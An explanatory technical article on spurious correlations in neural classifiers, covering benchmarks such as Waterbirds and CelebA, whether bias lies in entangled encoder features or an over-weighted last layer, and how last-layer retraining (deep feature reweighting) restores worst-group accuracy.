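# Where bias lies in a neural network: spurious and core features mixed in the encoder, and over-weighted bias features in the last layer

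## What are spurious features, and in which two parts of a network can bias lie?

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns one of a fixed set of labels to a picture. Training adjusts the network's parameters until its outputs match the labels people have given to example pictures. The network can learn to use any property of the pictures that improves the match, even one unrelated to what the label means. If nearly all the cows in the training set stand on grass and nearly all the camels on sand, the colour of the ground predicts the label almost as well as the animal's shape does. A network that relies on the ground will tend to label a cow in the desert as a camel. Researchers call such a misleading pattern a spurious correlation, or a shortcut.

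A *core feature* is a property of the input that determines the label, such as the animal in a picture of an animal. A *spurious feature* (some papers write "bias feature") is correlated with the label in the training data but does not determine it. In statistics, a correlation is spurious when it is not causal, but machine-learning researchers use the word more loosely. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 65 papers and found very few that relied on a formal causal definition. Most authors asked whether a correlation was relevant to the task, whether it held on new data, whether a person would use it, or whether it did harm. Whether a feature is spurious therefore depends on what the classifier is for; for example, the background of a photo is spurious when the task is to identify birds but core when the task is to identify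 habitats.

### Waterbirds

Most work on the subject uses Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built for the purpose in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the birds of each kind appear on the matching background, so the *correlation strength* λ, the share of training examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label, is 0.95.

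A *group* is all the examples that share a label and a value of the spurious feature, which makes four groups here. A *minority group* is one in which the training correlation does not hold. The table gives the group sizes listed in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) and the test accuracies measured in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) for a network with ordinary training.

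| Group | Training images | Share | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73% | 99.6% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 4% | 86.5% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1% | 72.9% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22% | 96.5% |

(The text of Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, attaches the same four numbers to the wrong groups, giving 3,498 to waterbirds on water.)

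*Standard training*, also called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), adjusts the parameters to minimise the average loss over all training examples. The loss is a number that grows as the output departs from the correct label. Every image counts equally, so the 56 waterbirds on land carry 1.2% of the weight in that average.

High average accuracy can hide a failure on rare groups. On data with the training proportions, a classifier that ignores the bird and uses only the background is right 95% of the time, but it is wrong about every waterbird on land and every landbird on water. Researchers therefore report *worst-group accuracy*, the test accuracy on the group where the model does worst, which is zero for this classifier. Real networks fall between this classifier and a perfect one. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a fifty-layer image network pretrained on a large general photo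 collection, and obtained 97.3% on average and 60.0% in the worst group. The training accuracy did not reveal this gap, because the network classified every training image correctly, including the 56 rare ones, and made its errors only on new images.

The average also depends on how one weights the groups. Le and colleagues report an average of 91.2% on the Waterbirds test set, which splits each kind of bird evenly between land and water. Weighting their four accuracies by the training shares instead gives about 98% for the same network. Sagawa and colleagues use the training weights for their average of 97.3%.

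Worst-group accuracy under standard training also varies between papers. With a pretrained ResNet-50, it is 60.0% in the 2019 study, 68.9% in Izmailov and colleagues, and 73.8% in Kirichenko and colleagues. Differences in learning rate and training length presumably explain much of this variation. A ten-point gain over another paper's baseline therefore means little, and comparisons are safest within one paper.

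In *balanced data*, every group is equally common, so the spurious feature no longer predicts the label. The Waterbirds validation set comes close, with 467, 466, 133 and 133 images in its four groups, in the order of the table. Researchers who want strict balance draw the same number from each group.

### Other datasets, and who bears the errors

Nobody suffers when a program mistakes a gull for a sparrow. Other datasets put people in the minority group.

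CelebA is a dataset of celebrity photographs, and the task is to classify whether the person is blond. Gender is the spurious feature, since 94% of the blond people are women. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. The classifier that Sagawa and colleagues trained reached 94.8% accuracy on average but 41.1% in the worst group. Mistakes about hair colour matter little, but these follow the pattern of a system that works for one sex and fails for the other.

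CivilComments is a collection of online comments that a classifier must label as toxic or neutral. The spurious feature is whether a comment mentions a group of people, such as women, Muslims or Black people. About 58% of the toxic training comments and 38% of the neutral ones contain such a mention, according to the counts in Izmailov and colleagues. A classifier that relies on these mentions will flag harmless remarks by people talking about their own faith or sex, and will miss abuse that mentions no group. Neutral comments with a mention make up a third of the training data, so a group that breaks the correlation need not be rare. Worst-group accuracy after standard training was 61.0%.

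Le and colleagues studied skin lesions using 20,394 images from the archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC). Nearly half of the benign cases have a coloured patch stuck to the skin, and no malignant case does. To test the patch's effect, they pasted patches into 479 malignant test images. Their network recognised every benign lesion with a patch and 94.3% of those without, but only 64.4% of the malignant lesions without a patch, classifying the rest as benign. Adding a patch barely changed accuracy on malignant lesions (65.0%), so the patch cannot be the whole explanation. Malignant cases make up only about 12% of the training images, and that imbalance may harm accuracy as much as reliance on the patch does. Skin colour can also be a spurious feature. Yan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SWiFT*, cite a melanoma classifier that was trained mainly on light-skinned patients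 and performed poorly on dark skin.

The remaining datasets serve mainly for measurement:

- MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the classifier must decide whether the second contradicts the first, follows from it, or does neither. Words such as "never" are the spurious feature: about three quarters of the training pairs whose second sentence contains one are contradictions. The rarest group, with 1,521 of 206,175 examples, is entailment with a negation word.
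- Dominoes images join two small pictures, one above the other. In the version of Kirichenko and colleagues the top half shows a handwritten 0 or 1, which is easy to learn and spurious, and the bottom half holds the core feature, for example a car or a truck. The experimenter can set λ at will, up to 100%, where no minority examples exist at all.
- UrbanCars, from Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, has two spurious features at once. The label is the type of car (urban or country), and both the background and an object beside the car agree with it 95% of the time, independently of each other. That gives eight groups. Both cues mislead in 0.25% of the images, or 20 of the 8,000 training pictures.

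Standard training still leaves networks vulnerable to shortcuts, as it did in 2019. On UrbanCars, the effects of these shortcuts compound. In *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026), a ResNet-50 with standard training scored 98.5% on data with the same group proportions as the training set. A misleading background alone lowered accuracy by 8.3 points, and a misleading object alone lowered it by 10.1. Together they lowered it by 61.4 points, and accuracy in the worst group fell to 20.0%.

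### A classifier in two parts

These failures all look alike from outside. To say where in the network one arises, it helps to cut the network in two. The *encoder* consists of all layers up to the last, and turns an input x into a list of numbers e(x), the *feature vector*. In a ResNet-50 the list has 2,048 entries. The *last layer*, or classification head, multiplies each entry by a weight and adds up the results:

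score = w·e(x) = w₁e₁(x) + w₂e₂(x) + … + w_d e_d(x)

With two classes, the network needs only one score, whose sign determines the class, such as positive for waterbird and negative for landbird. (A constant term, left out here, shifts the threshold.) With more classes, each class has its own set of weights. Nearly all of the computation happens in the encoder. The last layer only weights each entry, positively or negatively, and adds up the results.

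Izmailov and colleagues write in their discussion that two factors affect worst-group performance: how well the encoder represents the core features, and how much weight the last layer assigns to them. Kirichenko and colleagues describe the last-layer fault as spurious features having a high weight. The two descriptions are nearly equivalent, because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change the network's answers, so only the ratio of core to spurious weight matters.

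A toy example shows why it matters where the bias lies. Let c be +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and let s be +1 for a water background and −1 for a land background.

Suppose the encoder separates the core feature c from the spurious feature s, so that e(x) = (c, s), and training gives the last layer the weights (1, 2). The score is then c + 2s. When the bird matches its background, the score is +3 or −3 and the classifier is correct. A waterbird on land scores 1 − 2 = −1, so the classifier calls it a landbird. The error comes entirely from the last layer, and changing the weights to (1, 0) fixes it.

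Suppose instead that the encoder outputs a single number, c + 2s. The classifier makes the same mistakes, but changing the weight can't fix them, because a positive weight leaves all four answers as they were and a negative one reverses them. The fault is therefore in the encoder. A second entry equal to c − s would fix this, since the first entry plus twice the second is 3c and the background cancels. Mixing in the encoder is a matter of degree, and the important question is whether some weighting of the entries can undo it.

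This mixing is called *entanglement*: the same entries or directions of the feature vector respond to both core and spurious features. Some later papers treat it as the encoder's only contribution to bias. *BMFT* (2024), a method for debiasing medical classifiers, traces bias to entangled features in the encoder and a wrong combination of features in the last layer, and Yan and colleagues build their method on the same division. The 2022 statement is broader because it also covers encoders that represent the core feature badly without entanglement. For example, an encoder that never learned to tell the birds apart and output only s would represent the core feature as badly as possible, but its features would not be entangled.

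The toy case also illustrates the main test for telling the faults apart, *last-layer retraining*, which keeps the encoder fixed and fits new last-layer weights, usually on balanced data. Any error this corrects was caused by the old weights. *Deep feature reweighting* (DFR), the 2022 version by Kirichenko and colleagues, fits the new weights with regularised logistic regression on held-out examples. The encoder's *core decodability* is the accuracy with which a linear classifier fitted in this way predicts the label.

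### Present, entangled, used

Three claims about a spurious feature are easy to run together: that it is present in the encoder, that it is entangled with the core feature, and that the last layer uses it. Take a picture x and a copy x′ with the same bird on the other background. The score changes by

w·e(x′) − w·e(x) = w·(e(x′) − e(x))

The background is *present* if the difference e(x′) − e(x) is consistent enough across pictures for a linear classifier to identify the background from the feature vector. It is *entangled* with the bird if the same entries or directions also change when one swaps the bird and keeps the background. The last layer *uses* the background if the product of w and this difference is not zero.

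Encoders normally represent spurious features. When Izmailov and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict the background from a Waterbirds encoder's output, it was about 91% accurate even on its worst group. Across the pretrained encoders they tried, the background was on the whole about as easy to predict before training on Waterbirds as after, so the biased training did not put that information there. In the toy case with weights (1, 0), the background is fully present but does no harm because its weight is 0.

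Entanglement is harder to correct. In *Deep Attention Reweighting*, Chew and Wang (2026) explain that when an entry encodes both features, keeping it preserves the spurious information, but suppressing it also removes core information. Le and colleagues found some neurons in their skin-lesion network that responded to the lesion, some that responded to the patch, and some that responded to both.

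A network may not use information that can be read from its activations, so use has to be tested separately. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image network to count objects and then transplanted internal activations from one picture's run into another's. In the final layers, they could read the count from activations at the positions of individual objects with over 90% accuracy, yet transplanting those activations did not change the answer. In the middle layers, the count was barely readable at the same positions, but transplants changed the answer. Their images were simple black shapes with no spurious feature, but the same caution applies to spurious features, and *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) repeat it for probes in general. Even a faint trace of the background can affect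 the score substantially if the last layer gives it a large weight. A shift of 0.1 in an entry of the feature vector with a weight of 10 moves the score as far as a shift of 1 with a weight of 1. To show that the network uses the background, one has to change the background, or remove its trace from that vector, and see whether the score moves.

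## Does a network trained on biased data still learn the core features?

A network that misclassifies waterbirds over land may still have an encoder that represents the bird well, and then only the last layer needs repair. Experiments since 2022 suggest that this is usually true if the training data include some minority examples or the encoder learned the core feature beforehand. Earlier work gave reason to expect the opposite.

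### Simple features against complex ones

*Simplicity bias* is the tendency of standard training to find simple functions even where complex ones would fit as well. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, argued that this bias can be extreme. They built artificial data whose features they could rank by simplicity, measured by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to separate the classes with that feature alone. A "linear" feature needs one piece, because one class has high values and the other low. A "5-slab" feature needs four, because the classes alternate in five bands.

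Each feature predicted the label perfectly by itself. To see which ones a trained network used, Shah and colleagues randomised a feature at test time, giving each example a value drawn without regard to its label. The network's performance fell to chance when they randomised the linear feature, but did not change when they randomised all the slab features at once, even with 249 slab features and only one linear feature. The same networks learned the slab features once the linear feature was removed, so they had enough capacity to do so.

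The first Dominoes images gave the same result. In every training image, the digit in the top half and the car or truck in the bottom half both matched the label. Four standard image networks, including a ResNet-50, classified by the digit and ignored the vehicle, although one of the four reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone.

This preference persisted even when the simple feature was the worse predictor. In one dataset, the linear feature could predict only 95% of the labels, while each 7-slab feature could predict all of them. Small networks still relied on the linear feature alone and reached only about 95% test accuracy. Their training accuracy was 98% or higher, so they presumably memorised the training examples that the linear feature could not predict.

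These experiments measured which features the output uses, so the encoders may still have represented the slabs. One theorem in the paper is about the encoder: in a network with a single hidden layer, training leaves the hidden units' weights on a 3-slab feature close to their random starting values while the weights on the linear feature grow. The setting is very artificial, however. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that demonstrations of extreme simplicity bias used semi-synthetic images, such as coloured digits and Dominoes, because the field had no general and rigorous definition of a feature.

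In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained image networks on pictures of objects in ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. They then froze the networks and fitted linear classifiers to read each property from the upper layers. These classifiers beat chance even on an untrained network, and were most accurate for colour, then shape, then texture. When colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly, the classifiers could read colour almost perfectly from the trained network, but shape much less accurately. In some layers shape was harder to read than before training, so the network had lost information about shape even though shape predicted every label.

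Their second experiment used strings of 32 bits. The first half contained an easy feature, which a linear layer could read, and the second half contained a hard one, which required combining bits non-linearly. The hard feature agreed with the label 90% of the time. A small network relied more on the easy feature even when it agreed with the label only 80% of the time. Linear classifiers could read the hard feature reliably only from networks that used it, and non-linear classifiers did little better. Here the information was largely missing from the encoder, so no new last layer could have recovered it.

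It is less clear how far this applies to Waterbirds. The networks had only 256 training examples, and the hard feature disagreed with the label in a tenth of them, so it was not strictly a core feature. In the image experiments where one property always determined the label and another agreed with it between 10% and 90% of the time, training always made the determining property easier to decode.

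### Removing the background

Kirichenko and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds by removing the spurious feature, the background, from test images. They made versions of the training set with correlation strengths of 50%, 95% and 100%, the last of which had no minority images. They took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, and trained a separate copy on each version. They then tested each network on ordinary images and on the same birds against plain grey, where there are only two groups, one for each kind of bird.

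| Training images | Worst group, ordinary images | Worst group, birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Correlation 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Correlation 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network trained without any pictures of waterbirds on land was only 38.4% accurate on its worst group, yet it recognised birds on grey backgrounds almost as well as a network trained on grey backgrounds. It did this with its original last layer, so it had learned to tell the birds apart and gave that information a weight of the right sign, but the background outweighed it. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the score for a whole picture was close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone, which explains why deleting the background works so well.

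A worst-group accuracy in the seventies does not prove that a network learned a shortcut. The network in the bottom row of the table was trained only on grey backgrounds, so it cannot have learned any correlation with the background. Its worst-group accuracy on ordinary images was still 75.2%, about the same as that of the network trained at 95%. Unfamiliar backgrounds must have lowered its accuracy in some other way.

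The network does not inherently favor backgrounds either. Kirichenko and colleagues reversed the task, making the background the label and the bird the spurious feature. Worst-group accuracy was 77.4% at a correlation of 95% and 36.1% at 100%. With the bird removed, it was 93.1% and 92.7%, respectively.

Passing the grey-background test shows that the encoder responds to the bird, but not that the bird can be decoded from the feature vector when a misleading background is also in the picture. In the toy example, where c stands for the bird and s for the background, an encoder that outputs only the number c + 2s mixes the two inseparably. If a grey background counts as s = 0, however, the output is just c and the encoder passes. Testing for decodability therefore requires decoding the core feature from complete images.

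### Decoding the core feature from Dominoes

Kirichenko and colleagues tested this on Dominoes with a ResNet-20 that started from random weights, so pretraining could not help. The top half of each image showed a 0 or 1. The bottom half determined the label and showed either a handwritten 7 or 9, a coat or dress, or a car or truck, depending on the version of the dataset. The correlation between the halves was 95%, 99% or 100%.

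They first repeated the removal test by blacking out the top half. But an empty half looks more like a 1 than a 0, because a 1 contains fewer white pixels. So they also measured core decodability on balanced images with both halves in place.

At 100% correlation, the networks scored 0% in the worst group, as expected from the 2020 results. The core feature could still be decoded with high accuracy when it was a digit or a piece of clothing, but not when it was a vehicle. At 95% and 99% correlation, decoding for all three sources was nearly as accurate as a network trained and tested on the bottom halves alone. Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that the core feature can be decoded with high accuracy unless the correlation is perfect and the two features differ greatly in complexity, as a digit and a vehicle do.

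A control experiment narrows this conclusion. High decodability does not prove that the network learned the core feature from the biased data, because features learned for one purpose often serve another. The control networks were trained on the top digit alone, a 0 or a 1, and then given a new last layer fitted on the complete images. They reached 92.5% for 7s and 9s, 92.1% for clothing and 61.4% for vehicles. Networks trained on Dominoes at 95% and 99% correlation did better on all three. At 100%, the network did better only for 7s and 9s, with about 99%, while its features for clothing and vehicles were no better than those learned from the top digit alone.

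When the correlation was perfect, coats were decodable mainly because detectors for pen strokes happen to work on coats. A randomly initialised network clearly learned the core feature without any minority examples in only one Dominoes dataset, where both halves are handwritten digits. This is not surprising, because if the simple feature predicts every training label, learning anything else does little to reduce the loss.

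Kirichenko and colleagues also coloured handwritten digits, grouped them into five classes and gave each class a typical colour. The table shows how well a small network trained on these digits did on its worst group, before and after the researchers refitted its last layer on balanced data.

| Correlation strength | Standard training | Core feature decoded |
|---|---|---|
| No correlation | 94.5% | – |
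| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 90% | 66.0% | 92.6% |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 99.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 77.3% |

The paper describes the decoded results as close to optimal. That is fair for correlation strengths up to 95%, where refitting the last layer raises worst-group accuracy from 40.8% to within three points of a network trained without the correlation. At 99.5% and 100%, the decoded accuracy is 14 and 17 points below that network's. Most of the failure at these strengths still comes from the last layer, but the encoder is also measurably worse.

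According to Kirichenko and colleagues, none of this contradicts Shah and colleagues, who tested Dominoes only with a 100% predictive simple feature and looked only at the output. That is right for Dominoes, but it leaves out Shah and colleagues' artificial dataset, in which the simple feature was 95% predictive and the networks still did not use perfectly predictive complex features. Shah and colleagues measured outputs there too, so it remains open whether the encoders represented the complex features.

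### How much comes from pretraining

The Waterbirds network in the grey-background test was pretrained on ImageNet, which includes many kinds of bird, so it may have learned to recognize birds before it was trained on Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues separated the effects of the two datasets by leaving out one at a time. The figures are worst-group accuracies with a last layer fitted on balanced data.

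| How the encoder learned | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | 88.7% | 73.1% |
| The biased dataset only, from random weights | 53.9% | 85.0% |
| ImageNet, then the biased dataset | 92.9% | 88.3% |

On Waterbirds, the core features come almost entirely from ImageNet pretraining. A ResNet-50 trained from random weights on only the 4,795 training images scores 6.9% in its worst group. Retraining the last layer raises this to 53.9%, barely above chance, because the encoder never learned the bird features. The 94.0% on grey backgrounds at perfect correlation therefore mainly shows that biased training did not destroy the features the network had already learned.

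The result is different on CelebA, which has 34 times as many training images. An encoder trained only on the biased data comes within about three points of the pretrained one, and it beats ImageNet features not trained on CelebA by twelve. This is some of the best evidence that standard training on natural, biased images teaches the core feature, though hair colour is surely easier to learn than the difference between a gull and a sparrow.

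Izmailov and colleagues widened the comparison to 236 networks: 78 on Waterbirds, 78 on CelebA, and 40 on each of two harder datasets, FMOW and CXR-14. In FMOW, the classifier must sort satellite images into 62 kinds of building and land use, and accuracy is reported for the region of the world where it is lowest. In CXR-14, the classifier must detect a collapsed lung in chest X-rays, and the spurious feature is the chest drain that doctors insert to treat the condition. Izmailov and colleagues measured core decodability before and after training on the target dataset.

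On Waterbirds, training often made little difference. Decoding from an ImageNet ResNet-50 that had never seen the dataset reached 88.2%, against 92.9% after training. A comparison of training methods in the same paper gives 91.1% for the trained network, so the gain is about three to five points. ConvNext Large, a newer convolutional network, went from 94.0% before training to 94.3% after. It was pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, whose roughly 22,000 categories include many of the bird species in Waterbirds.

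For this reason they advise against using Waterbirds as a primary measure of feature learning, especially with large-scale pretraining. A method that appears to improve an encoder's features on this dataset may have taught it almost nothing, because the features were there at the start. Waterbirds remains useful for studying the last layer, because the encoder already has good core features and the training data cont ​ain a strong spurious correlation that can lead the last layer to weight them poorly. Researchers have kept the usual set-up. For example, *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) starts from an ImageNet ResNet-50 for both Waterbirds and CelebA.

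Training on the target data helped every network on the other datasets. On CelebA, the best decoding accuracy was 88.3% without this training and 92.2% with it. The gain was far larger on MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. BERT-Base, a standard pretrained language network, rose from 37.4%, close to guessing among the three classes, to 73.8%. DeBERTa-Large, a stronger network, rose from 61.8% to 84.8%. All of the training datasets were biased, yet these networks still learned much of the core feature from them.

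Pretraining was just as necessary on MultiNLI. BERT-Base with random initial weights reached only 45.4% after the same training, while a linear classifier could detect the spurious negation words from its feature vectors with 94.9% worst-group accuracy. Neither pretraining on general text nor training on the task was enough alone. Image networks that started from random weights did much worse than pretrained ones on Waterbirds and FMOW, and somewhat worse on CelebA. The pretraining method mattered less. Pretraining on labelled images worked best, but methods that learn from unlabelled images came close.

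### Architecture and regularisation

Izmailov and colleagues found that networks with higher average accuracy on data like the training set generally had higher core decodability. The relation was roughly linear on Waterbirds, CelebA and FMOW, but not on CXR-14. It held for both convolutional networks and vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, and neither family had a clear advantage at a given average accuracy. Some of the transformers used poorly suited training settings, so the comparison may understate how well they can do.

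The choice of encoder could matter a great deal. The best ConvNext Large reached 97.2% on Waterbirds after last-layer refitting, six points above the ResNet-50 in the same comparison. On FMOW, which has 62 classes, the best result was only 50.6%. That is far above chance, but a good last layer cannot make up for everything the encoder lacks on a hard problem.

Ranking the networks by worst-group accuracy before refitting would have given a different order. On CelebA, the best network by that measure was a ResNet-101, at 51%, even though its average accuracy was lower than ConvNext XLarge's. Izmailov and colleagues take such cases to mean that some networks do well on rare groups because their last-layer weights are better, without representing the core feature any better.

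Regularisation, which restrains a network from fitting its training data too closely, had smaller effects on the encoder:

- **Weight decay** shrinks all weights a little at every step. On CelebA, training without it cost about five points of worst-group accuracy compared with the best setting, yet that network had the highest core decodability of all. The decay had improved the last layer and not the encoder. Too much of it harms both: on MultiNLI, decodability was 73.8% at a setting of 0, 74.6% at 1 and 39.9% at 10.
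- **Data augmentation** alters the training images at random. AugMix, which blends several distorted copies of an image, did best on all four image datasets, but plain images were nearly as good except on X-rays. MixUp, which blends two different images, lowered decodability on FMOW from 42% to 30%. Erasing random rectangles hurt on Waterbirds, perhaps because a rectangle can easily hide the small bird and rarely hides the whole background.
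- **Training length** hardly mattered. Five epochs, or passes through the data, were enough for nearly the best decodability on every dataset, and further training did not reduce it even where it made the network's own worst-group accuracy fall.

In these networks, the core feature became decodable early in training and stayed decodable. This last result is at odds with a natural reading of simplicity bias, in which the spurious feature gradually displaces the core feature from the encoder. But these networks were pretrained, and networks trained from scratch learn the spurious feature first. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) describes the core feature in such networks as largely ignored early in training.

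### Newer tests without a head start

In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran a newer test of core decodability, comparing two ways of updating a network's weights. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves each weight in proportion to its gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. Adam also divides each step by the recent size of that weight's gradient, so a weak but steady signal can still move a weight a long way. A complex feature may well supply such a signal.

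On Dominoes with cars and trucks, at a correlation of 95%, the worst-group accuracies were as follows:

| | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 0.8% | 14.2% |
| Top half blacked out | 1.7% | 20.6% |
| Core feature decoded | 71.0% | 84.7% |

Both networks performed very poorly on the worst group, and retraining the last layer recovered most of the lost accuracy in each. The difference of almost 14 points in the bottom row comes from the encoders, since both new last layers were trained on the same kind of balanced data. The choice of optimiser changed how much of the core feature the encoder made available to the last layer.

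The SGD column also differs from the 2022 results. Kirichenko and colleagues trained with SGD on the same kind of images at the same correlation, and reported good accuracy on ordinary images and near-optimal decoding. Differences in the network, learning rate or training length presumably explain the discrepancy. Whatever the cause, correlation strength alone does not determine how well an encoder will represent the core feature, and the rule that any correlation below 100% is safe looks too generous.

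Vasudeva and colleagues found a wider gap on an artificial dataset of 50-bit strings. The label depended on eight of the bits through a rule that combined them step by step, and one other bit was the spurious feature, with a correlation strength of 0.9. They trained a three-layer network on these strings, for which pretraining on photographs or text could not help. After they refit the last layer, the correlation between the network's answers and the core rule was 0.51 with SGD and 0.87 with Adam. For two equally scored answers, a correlation r corresponds to an accuracy of (1 + r)/2, or about 76% and 94% here. The SGD encoder had missed a good part of the rule, although test accuracy was 89.6%.

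A doctoral thesis, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026), also points to this conclusion. Yunis trained networks in successive rounds with a modified form of gradient descent meant to make them learn more varied features. Natural-image content was substantially easier to decode from the middle layers of late-round networks than from those of early-round networks. A network can therefore learn information under one training procedure that it leaves out under another. The demonstration covers only simple settings and middle layers, from which the last layer does not take input directly.

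The amount of data may matter as much as the optimiser. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as an attempt to describe the training labels in as few bits as possible. The total has two parts, the bits needed to state a rule and the bits needed to correct its mistakes. A shortcut is cheap to state. If it agrees with a two-class label in a share λ of n examples, correcting it costs about n·H(λ) bits, where

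H(λ) = −λ log₂ λ − (1 − λ) log₂(1 − λ)

At λ = 0.95 this is 0.29 bits per example, or roughly 1,400 bits for a dataset the size of Waterbirds. A complex rule that makes no mistakes is worth having only if stating it takes fewer than 1,400 bits more than stating the shortcut. With ten times the data, this limit is ten times as large. At λ = 1 the limit is zero for any amount of data, which fits the failure on vehicles in Dominoes.

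On a semi-synthetic benchmark, Marty and colleagues found that networks moved from simple to complex features in the same order as an ideal compressor. This would help explain why an encoder starting from random weights learned hair colour from 162,770 images but not birds from 4,795, although the two tasks also differ in difficulty. Their theory also predicts that more data is not always safer, since a smaller dataset can keep the network from learning a complex feature that is an unreliable cue, such as some intricate property of the surroundings.

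## What does retraining only the last layer achieve?

If the encoder already represents the core feature but the last layer gives it too little weight, retraining only that layer should fix the network. When Kirichenko and colleagues tried this on the standard benchmarks, worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA, about as high as with the best methods that train the whole network to reduce bias.

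### The method step by step

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) needs the ordinary training set and a smaller held-out set in which every example's group is known. Kirichenko and colleagues used each benchmark's validation set as the held-out set.

1. Train the network on the training set in the standard way, ignoring groups.
2. Discard the last layer and keep the encoder fixed.
3. Run the held-out examples through the encoder and store their feature vectors. Rescale each entry so that it has mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
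4. Draw a balanced subset. Keep every example from the smallest group and pick the same number at random from each of the others. On Waterbirds this gives 4 × 133 = 532 images.
5. Fit a logistic regression with an ℓ1 penalty to the subset.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 ten times with new random subsets, and average the ten sets of weights.

In step 5, let zᵢ be the rescaled feature vector of example i and let yᵢ be +1 or −1 according to its class. The fit chooses the weights w and a constant b to minimise

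Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·zᵢ + b))) + α(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|)

The first part is small when the scores have the right sign and are far from zero. The second part is the ℓ1 penalty, which grows with the size of every weight and tends to set the weights of unhelpful entries to exactly zero. A ResNet-50 outputs 2,048 entries but Waterbirds supplies only 532 balanced images, so an unpenalised fit can separate those images by accidental patterns. Without the penalty, worst-group accuracy was 87.7% on Waterbirds and 86.0% on CelebA.

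The strength of the penalty, α, is the only setting to tune. Kirichenko and colleagues fitted the layer on half of the held-out data with each of seven strengths, compared worst-group accuracy on the other half, and then refitted the layer on all the held-out data with the best strength.

Averaging uses majority examples that a single draw would leave out. Because the score is linear in the weights, the single averaged layer gives the average of the ten separate classifiers' scores. On CelebA, one fit reached about 85%, and the average of three reached 88.6%.

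Fitting a new last layer takes little compute, because the encoder processes each example only once. Even with 1.2 million images, it takes minutes on a single graphics processor. The result depends only moderately on the original network's accuracy. One Waterbirds network, trained with stronger weight decay, was 24.1% accurate on its worst group, and retraining the last layer raised this to 88.0%.

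Refitting more of the network on the same balanced data did not help. A few hundred images are enough to fit a linear layer but far too few to train an encoder. Kirichenko and colleagues reset different numbers of layers and retrained them. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 93.1% when they retrained the last layer or the last two, 90.7% for the last block, and 35.6% for the whole network. On CelebA, it fell steadily from 88.3% to 77.8% as they retrained more layers.

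### Fresh examples and equal groups

DFR fits the new layer on examples that the encoder has never seen, even where the training set contains more minority examples, because the encoder memorises examples it was trained on. Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen (2022) developed a similar method at the same time as DFR, in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*. They trained a network on 70% of the Waterbirds training images. It correctly classified all 38 waterbirds on land in those images, but only 8 of the 18 in the remaining 30%.

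The feature vectors of memorised images predict the label in ways that do not carry over to new images. In the toy example, suppose the feature vector had a third entry, m, that gives the right label for memorised images and is zero for all others. A last layer fitted on training images could put most of its weight on m, which would be useless at test time. Kirichenko and colleagues saw such a shift between training and test images when they plotted the feature vectors in two dimensions. For minority groups, the vectors of reused training images lay apart from those of test images, while the vectors of held-out images did not.

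They also compared several ways of refitting the layer. The table gives worst-group accuracies.

| Data for the new last layer | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Reused training data, balanced sampling | 76.5% | 56.1% |
| Held-out data, balanced sampling | 89.2% | 67.7% |
| Reused training data, equal subsets | 90.2% | 80.7% |
| Held-out data, equal subsets (DFR) | 92.9% | 88.3% |

Balanced sampling keeps all the data and draws each group equally often, so the same few minority examples recur many times. Equal subsets discard majority examples instead. (The versions with equal subsets also use the ℓ1 penalty and averaging, so the subsets may not explain the whole difference.)

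Retraining on held-out data worked better than retraining on training data in every pairing. The amount of data can't explain this on CelebA, where the validation set has only 182 blond men and the training set, which the encoder had already fitted, has 1,387.

Kirichenko and colleagues also removed the minority groups from the encoder's training data and used those examples to fit the last layer. Compared with fitting the last layer on data the encoder had already been trained on, this raised worst-group accuracy from 80.7% to 89.0% on CelebA and from 58.0% to 66.5% on CivilComments, and barely changed it on Waterbirds. The CelebA encoder was trained without any blond men, yet the new last layer worked better with it than with an encoder that had memorised them.

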